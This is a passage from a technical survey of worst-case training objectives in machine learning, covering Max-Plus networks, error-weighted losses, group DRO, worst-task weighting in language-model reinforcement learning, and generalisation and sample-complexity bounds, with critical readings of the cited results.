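| network and objective | worst training loss | average training loss | training accuracy | worst test loss | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network, average loss | 27.63 | 0.05 | 99.15% | 27.63 | 88% |
| Max-Plus network, average loss | 5.02 | 1.23 | 69% | 4.55 | 69% |
| Max-Plus network, worst loss | 1.64 | 1.21 | 91.54% | 3.59 | 88.75% |

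Enaieh and Fercoq conclude that the worst loss is the more effective objective for this network on large data sets. The table does not support this, because the network trained on the average loss ended with a higher average loss than the one trained on the worst loss. Training on the average therefore did not come close to the minimum average loss, and the comparison reflects how well each training run worked as well as the choice of objective.

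The results for the ordinary network are also doubtful. Its worst loss is exactly −log(10⁻¹²), so the software probably capped it. Its reported average test loss of 0.047 is impossible at 88% accuracy, because the 12% of images it misclassifies each have a loss of at least 0.69, which alone would bring the average to at least 0.08.

A smaller experiment, on 105 iris flowers, gives a cleaner comparison. Training the Max-Plus network on the average loss gave an average loss of 0.16 and a worst loss of 1.03. Training it on the worst loss gave an average loss of 0.25 and a worst loss of 0.43, and this second network classified all the training flowers correctly. When Enaieh and Fercoq set the initial weights from training examples, all ten runs reached a lower worst loss than any run from random weights.

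### Giving large errors more weight

A gentler approach is to keep squared error but give more weight to points with large errors. In *HiPreNets*, Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026) train a small network to fit a known function, then three more in turn, each on the errors that remain. Before each stage, they divide the remaining errors by the largest one. Each point's weight is 1 plus the absolute value of its rescaled error, so no point has more than twice the weight of another.

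They also tried drawing training points with probability proportional to their errors. The table shows the largest error on a million validation points for five physics formulas, relative to training with plain squared error.

| formula | weighted loss | weighted sampling | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell curve | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| gravitational force | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| gravitational energy | 2.86 | 1.56 | 2.98 |
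| refraction angle | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| distance from two angles and a length | 1.72 | 2.43 | 0.62 |

The weighted loss reduced the largest error for three formulas. For the other two, it raised both the largest error and the root-mean-square error. Mulle and colleagues suggest that the later networks may overfit a few heavily weighted points. They also state that weighted sampling reduced both kinds of error for four of the five formulas, but their tables show a lower largest error for only three when we compare, as they do, the best result with weighted sampling to the best without it.

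In another experiment, they trained a small extra network around the worst validation point to correct the error there. For gravitational energy, this cut the largest validation error by 93%, but the largest error on a million new points by only 11%. Before the correction, the largest error on the new points was already nine times that on the validation points. So even a million points can miss the worst part of the region, which is why Bemporad's method searches for it.

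For the distance formula, the correction raised the largest error on new points from 0.00096 to 0.0014. The worst point for this formula switches between two corners of the region from one sample to the next. Adding a second correction lowered the largest error to 0.00089.

### Language models

Language-model training applies worst-case objectives to groups of data or tasks, so N is small. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, the 2023 method DoReMi. DoReMi trains a small model to minimise the largest excess loss over a reference model across text domains. The resulting domain weights determine the data mixture for a larger model.

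Subtracting the reference model's loss gives a form of regret, so a domain whose loss no model can reduce does not take all the weight. *ProMix* (2026) applies the same idea to robot training data. *GRAPE* (2025) instead gives the most weight to tasks whose losses are falling most slowly in relative terms.

More recent work uses worst-task objectives in reinforcement learning. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question, scores them, and makes answers with above-average scores more likely. GRPO's own loss is a poor guide for weighting tasks because it can be zero both when all answers are right and when all are wrong, so the paper uses the scores instead.

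When tasks were weighted by score alone, nearly all the weight went to the worst task, then jumped to another task when that one became the worst. One task got almost no weight after the early steps. The proposed method instead adds a task's recent improvement to λ times its score, and raises the weight of tasks where this sum is low. A large λ brings the method close to the strict worst-task objective.

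How much each task contributes to training depends on both its weight and how many of its questions produce a gradient. GRPO gets no gradient from a question if all the answers to it get the same score, which happens much more often in some tasks than in others. The method therefore draws more questions until the proportions of usable questions match the intended task weights, or it reaches a resampling limit.

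Ramesh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on nine tasks: arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles, each at three levels of difficulty. With λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, which was 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO. DAPO is the fairer comparison for judging the task weights because it also replaces questions without a gradient. Raising λ improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average. In a test with 7 billion parameters and a wider mix of tasks, the method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours.

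*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics questions by how often the model has recently solved them. It weights each group by the exponential of a running average of that group's loss, which approximates log-sum-exp smoothing of the worst group loss. In a small study, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler group method and 39.6% with the paper's method. The paper's method spread its weight over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 for the simpler one.

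In the main experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 63.7% of benchmark questions in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 56.3% after GRPO. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are somewhat optimistic.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from focusing on the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues compute the weights from GRPO's loss. By Ramesh and colleagues' argument, that loss may not distinguish questions the model always fails from those it always solves. The groups also change during training, because a question moves to an easier group as the model learns to solve it. The maximum is then no longer over N fixed functions of w, so the guarantees for the worst loss do not directly apply.

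## Does a lower worst loss on the training data help on unseen data?

A lower worst loss on the training data can help on unseen data when the cases that matter are rare in the training data. If rare cases make up 0.5% of the data, a model with an average error of 1% may fail on all of them. A model whose worst zero-one loss is 0 gets every training example right, including the rare ones. Its accuracy on new rare cases depends on how many rare cases the training data contain and on how flexible the model is.

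Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler make this case against a standard argument for stopping early. Let V be the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. For any model in the class, up to constants and logarithms, the error on unseen data is at most

training error + √(training error × V/N) + V/N.

Once the training error is below V/N, lowering it further hardly changes this bound. One or a few passes of stochastic gradient descent often reach that level.

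But this is only an upper bound, and real problems can behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, a positive point is (a, 1) with probability 1 − epsilon and (a, −2a) otherwise, and negative points are the same with the signs reversed. If the training data include both the common and the rare kind, a linear classifier with no training errors is right on every new point. With a = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.001, 12,000 examples are enough with probability 99%. Ignoring constants, stochastic gradient descent on a standard convex loss needs about 1/(a epsilon) = 100,000 steps to classify the rare kind correctly, or about eight passes over the data. Focused Online Learning needs about 1/epsilon + 1/a = 1,100 steps.

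### When a few rare examples are enough

If only a fraction r of the examples are rare cases, reducing the error on them to epsilon could take on the order of V/(r epsilon) examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that far fewer are enough if the typical examples already rule out most models.

Consider only the models with an error of at most epsilon on typical cases, and let V′ be the VC dimension of this smaller class. Suppose that none of them has an error between epsilon and c on rare cases, so each is either good on rare cases or clearly bad. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

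V/epsilon + V′/(c r)

examples are enough for any model without training errors to have an error of at most epsilon on both kinds of case. With V = 1,000, V′ = 10, r = 0.001, epsilon = 0.01 and c = 1/8, this is 180,000 examples, of which about 180 are rare. The simpler estimate is 100 million examples, of which 100,000 are rare.

Their example is face detection. A model can learn from typical pictures that faces are elliptical and have features such as eyes and a nose, but it may not learn which features are necessary. A watermelon can be elliptical and have marks that look like eyes. Suppose the remaining candidates are rules that require some subset of eyes, nose, mouth and skin colour, and the correct rule requires all four. Suppose also that each feature is the only one missing in at least 1/8 of the rare cases. A rule that leaves out a feature then wrongly accepts at least 1/8 of the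 rare cases, so c = 1/8.

With 45 rare examples, the chance that some feature is never the missing one is at most 4 × (7/8)⁴⁵, or about 1%. If every feature is the missing one at least once, only the correct rule has no training errors. But if those 45 examples are part of a training set of 45,000, a model with an average error of 0.1% could get all of them wrong.

The theorem applies to any model without training errors, whichever objective produced it. It also depends heavily on c. Two of the three conference reviewers of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's paper asked why c should be much larger than epsilon in practice. The face illustration shows how it could be, but nobody measured c on real pictures. If c equals epsilon, the only saving on the rare cases comes from V′ being smaller than V.

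### The face-detection experiment of 2016

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested Focused Online Learning by training a convolutional network with 710,642 weights to tell whether small crops from photographs showed faces. They first trained a network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and kept only the crops that it labelled correctly. This left 28,000 faces and 246,000 other crops. They used 90% of all these crops, about 246,000, for training.

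| | passes over the data | training error | test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Online Learning | about 30 | 0 | 0.14% |
| stochastic gradient descent | 14,000 | 0.13% | 0.35% |

On the roughly 27,400 test crops, these rates correspond to about 38 and 96 mistakes. At a training error of 0.13%, only about one in 12 uniformly drawn batches of 64 contains a misclassified crop. Focused Online Learning samples half of each batch according to its weights, so about 32 of the 64 crops should be informative.

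The shrinking step size may also have slowed stochastic gradient descent. The published schedule reduces it to about 1/7 of its initial value after 30 passes and about 1/630 after 14,000. Networks trained on the average loss now routinely reach zero training error, so the experiment is weak evidence about current training.

With the same network and optimiser, AdaBoost reached zero training error after 20 passes, compared with 27 for Focused Online Learning. The test errors followed a similar pattern. However, AdaBoost's classifier was a weighted vote of ten networks, so each prediction took ten times as long.

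Filtering the crops guaranteed that some network could fit all those that remained. It also removed about 4,000 of the 32,000 original faces and 4,000 of the 250,000 other crops. The removed 3% presumably included many of the mislabelled and ambiguous crops, and perhaps many genuine rare cases. The test crops went through the same filter, so the experiment provides no evidence about data with wrong labels. One of the reviewers asked for a test on data that the network could not fit.

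### One bad example can fix the solution

Adding a fourth data point, 100, to the small example moves the minimax fit from 2.5 to 50, halfway between 0 and 100, and the mean from 2 to 26.5. With a million data points between 0 and 5, including 0, one extra point at 100 would move the mean by at most 0.0001, but the minimax fit would still move to 50.

The minimax fit is useless for the other data if the 100 is a typing error, but if the 100 is a real, rare case, we may want it to have this much influence. We cannot tell which it is from the losses alone, because a mislabelled example and a difficult one can have equally high losses.

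A large network can often memorise the bad example without losing accuracy on the others, but the ability to memorise every example creates a different problem for minimising the worst loss.

### Networks that fit every example

A network that brings every training loss to zero minimises both the average and the worst loss, so the choice between them can affect the result only through the path training takes. The theorem on rare examples does not help here either, because a network that can fit any labels on the training set has a VC dimension V of at least N, which makes V/epsilon larger than the number of examples available.

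Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on their bird pictures, celebrity faces and sentence pairs to minimise either the average loss or the worst group loss, under three conditions. The "strong penalty" multiplies the usual penalty on the squared length of w by 10,000 for the birds and by 1,000 for the faces. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in percent.

| data and training | training data, average loss | training data, worst group loss | test data, average loss | test data, worst group loss |
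|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds, standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| birds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| birds, early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| faces, standard | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| faces, strong penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| faces, early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| sentence pairs, standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| sentence pairs, early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

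With standard training, minimising the average loss and minimising the worst group loss both give nearly perfect accuracy on every training group but poor accuracy on the worst test group. The bird dataset is a partial exception. Both networks fit its training data perfectly, but the one trained on the worst group loss is 17 points more accurate on the worst test group.

Regularisation stops the network from fitting all the training data. When it is trained on the average loss, it fits the smallest groups poorly. Training on the worst group loss prevents this, and average test accuracy was at most 3 points lower than with the average loss.

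The rows with regularisation overstate the benefit, because the average-loss networks did worse on the birds and faces with regularisation than with standard training. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on validation data and included a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often. The worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

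| | average loss | equal sampling of groups | worst group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| faces | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

For the two image data sets, most of the gain comes from giving small groups more weight, and minimising the worst group loss adds 3 to 6 points. For the sentence pairs, equal sampling does not help. It fits the rarest group extremely closely and the other groups worse.

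A low training loss is also a less reliable sign of a low test loss when the group is small. With the strong penalty on the bird data, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is its number of training examples and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the bird data from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

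Later studies have mostly found that worst-group objectives help, but that simpler methods often do too. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used training sets of about 800 examples, group DRO generally corrected biased networks better than retraining only the last layer on balanced data. On some data it also lowered the network's confidence and its accuracy on majority groups.

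*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) keeps a network's features fixed and trains only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with the average loss, and averaged between 63% and 95% with methods designed for robustness, including a last-layer version of group DRO. The main analysis excludes 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was below a minimum set for each method, so it may understate how often training fails.

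These comparisons need group labels even when the training method does not. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final checkpoint of every method by its worst-group accuracy. According to *FairDropout* (2025), labelling groups by hand requires expertise in the task and is too expensive for large data sets.

### Excusing some of the examples

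Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest two standard ways to protect the worst loss from outliers. One is to train on a random subsample small enough that it probably contains none of them. If 10 of a million examples are outliers, a subsample of 1,000 has at most a 1% chance of including any. But the subsample must also contain enough rare cases. Their theorem applies if the million examples include at least 46,000 rare cases, so that the subsample contains at least 46 on average.

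The theorem as printed states that the subsample will contain half of all the rare examples, which is impossible here because half would be 23,000. The probability in the theorem matches half of the number expected in the subsample, or 23. Even with this correction, the method needs thousands of rare examples for every outlier.

They also suggest ignoring some of the examples. In the ideal version, we choose w and a set of at most K examples to ignore, so that the largest of the remaining losses is as small as possible. With K = 1, the small example with the extra point at 100 has its minimum at 2.5 again. Finding the best set is hard because there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000. Even the best set may contain the genuine rare cases instead of the errors.

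A convex version gives each loss a slack s_i ≥ 0, requires f_i(w) ≤ t + s_i, and limits the total slack to K. This limits the total amount by which losses exceed t, instead of the number of examples that exceed it. We can also replace the limit with a penalty on slack in the objective, as soft-margin support vector machines do. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation and its Application* (2020) studies problems of this form, where the penalty weight sets the balance between a lower original objective and fewer violated constraints.

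Minimising the worst group loss instead of the worst example loss also limits the influence of a single error. In a group of 56 pictures, one mislabelled picture has only 1/56 of the weight in the group's average loss. This does not help if a large share of the group's labels are wrong. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows arbitrary label noise when fitting a single neuron to several groups. Its efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible result for the worst mix of groups, but this guarantee is weak if noise makes the best result poor.

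### The average of the k largest losses

Sort the losses at w from largest to smallest and write them f_(1)(w), f_(2)(w) and so on. The average of the k largest is

A_k(w) = [f_(1)(w) + ... + f_(k)(w)] / k.

The average of the k largest losses equals the worst loss for k = 1 and the average loss for k = N. In finance and statistics it is called the conditional value at risk at level k/N. Like the sum of the k largest losses in lexicographic minimax, it is convex if the losses are.

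The same quantity comes from putting a price of 1/k on slack:

A_k(w) = min over t of [t + (1/k) Σ max(0, f_i(w) − t)].

This holds because, for any t, each of the k largest losses is at most t + max(0, f_i(w) − t), so their average is at most the expression in brackets. The two are equal when t is the k-th largest loss.

For the data 0, 1, 5 and 100, the results are as follows.

| k | w that minimises A_k | average loss | worst loss |
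|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,356.5 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,356.5 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 33.7 | 1,855.6 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 1,804.3 | 5,402 |

Increasing k reduces the outlier's influence, but never below its influence on the average, because the outlier is always among the k largest losses. With 1,000 examples and k = 100, the outlier has a weight of at most 1/100, compared with 1 in the worst loss and 1/1,000 in the average. Tilted losses offer a similar range of compromises between the average and the worst loss.

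Minimising A_k also limits the average loss of groups that nobody has labelled. Leqi, Huang and colleagues (2022) recommend it in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* when the data contain a minority whose members are not recorded. The average loss of any group with at least k members is at most A_k(w), since no set of k or more examples can have a higher average loss than the k examples with the largest losses. With k = 56, this bound covers the smallest group in the bird data without group labels, but it applies equally to any 56 mislabelled pictures.

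### How much data does a guarantee need?

For convex losses, the number of examples that determine the minimax fit gives a simple guarantee. Suppose that the N training examples and one new example come independently from the same distribution, and that the minimiser is unique. If we fit all N + 1 examples together, removing any one of them changes the solution for at most d + 1 choices. The new example can exceed the training maximum only if it is one of these, so by symmetry the chance is at most

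(d + 1)/(N + 1).

Fitting a constant to three data points gives 2/4. This is exact for a continuous distribution, because a fourth point has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

Carè, Garatti and Campi (2011), in *Randomized min-max optimization*, bound the whole distribution of this risk for the smaller training losses as well as the largest. They fitted 10 parameters to 3,000 examples by minimising the largest absolute error, which came to 5.55. With confidence 0.9997, at most 1.09% of errors on new examples exceed 5.55, at most about 4% exceed 4 and at most about 10% exceed 3.01. These bounds require no knowledge of the data distribution.

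The guarantee limits how often a new loss exceeds the training maximum, but not by how much. The losses for a group that makes up 0.3% of the population could all exceed that maximum. A training outlier with a very high loss also makes the guarantee less useful, since few new losses will exceed such a high maximum anyway.

If d is larger than N, the bound is above 1. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, instead count the training examples whose removal would change the solution. With 50 such examples among 2,000, the risk is likely to be close to 2.5%, even with 800 parameters. They extend this result to some problems outside convex optimisation, as long as those examples alone give the same solution.

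Mehta and colleagues prove a similar result for new tasks. They choose among a finite number of representations, each of which lets a model learn a new task from a few examples. If the largest training loss over T tasks is γ, the chance that a new task has an expected loss much above γ falls roughly as (log T)/T. With 1,000 tasks, 100 representations and losses between 0 and 1, this chance is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding bound based on the average loss does not shrink as T grows. If the average is γ/2, up to half of new tasks could still have an expected loss above γ.

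For N fixed groups, the aim is usually a classifier whose worst expected error over the groups is within epsilon of the best possible. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that about

(V + N)/epsilon²

examples in total are enough, up to logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. With V = 1,000, N = 100 and epsilon = 0.05, this is 440,000 examples, compared with 400,000 for a single group. Two conditions make this possible. The algorithm must choose which group to sample as it goes along, and it may return a random mixture of classifiers. If it must return a single classifier from the class, some problems require on the order of VN/epsilon² examples, or 40 million here.

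Noisy labels can make extra groups much more costly. If one classifier in the class is perfect on every group, the total falls to about (V + N)/epsilon. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume instead that one classifier is best for every group but that a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. The total is then at least on the order of

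V/epsilon + N × min(1/epsilon², V/epsilon).

With V = 1,000, N = 100 and epsilon = 0.01, the two formulas give 110,000 and 1.1 million examples. Checking each group takes the extra examples, even if each group can have its own classifier, because distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/epsilon² examples. Regret also requires getting within epsilon of each group's own unknown minimum, which can take a further N√V/epsilon examples.

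Groups may also overlap or come from a large family, such as every combination of age, sex and region. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that the number of examples must then grow with the VC dimensions of both the family of groups and the set of classifiers. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) shows that the error can grow by a factor of √(log N) even with only two classifiers to choose from.

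The average of the k largest losses, A_k, becomes harder to estimate as k shrinks. Leqi and colleagues bound the error in the estimated share of losses below any threshold, for all models at once. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 candidate models, this error is at most 0.018 with 99% confidence. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the error in A_k is at most N/k times as large. The bound is therefore 0.018 for the average loss, 0.18 for the worst 10% of losses and 1.8 for the worst 1%. The last bound is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

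Most of these results give little information about a large network trained on a small fixed group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) bounds the worst-group loss on unseen data by the best achievable value plus three terms: the effect of a penalty on the group weights, a sampling error for the best model, and the gap between training and unseen data for the trained model. The sampling error shrinks predictably as the groups grow. The gap depends on how strongly the network fits its training data, and was very large in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with standard training.

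Measuring that gap also requires enough test examples from each group. With 56 test pictures and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, which is larger than the gain over equal sampling on the birds.
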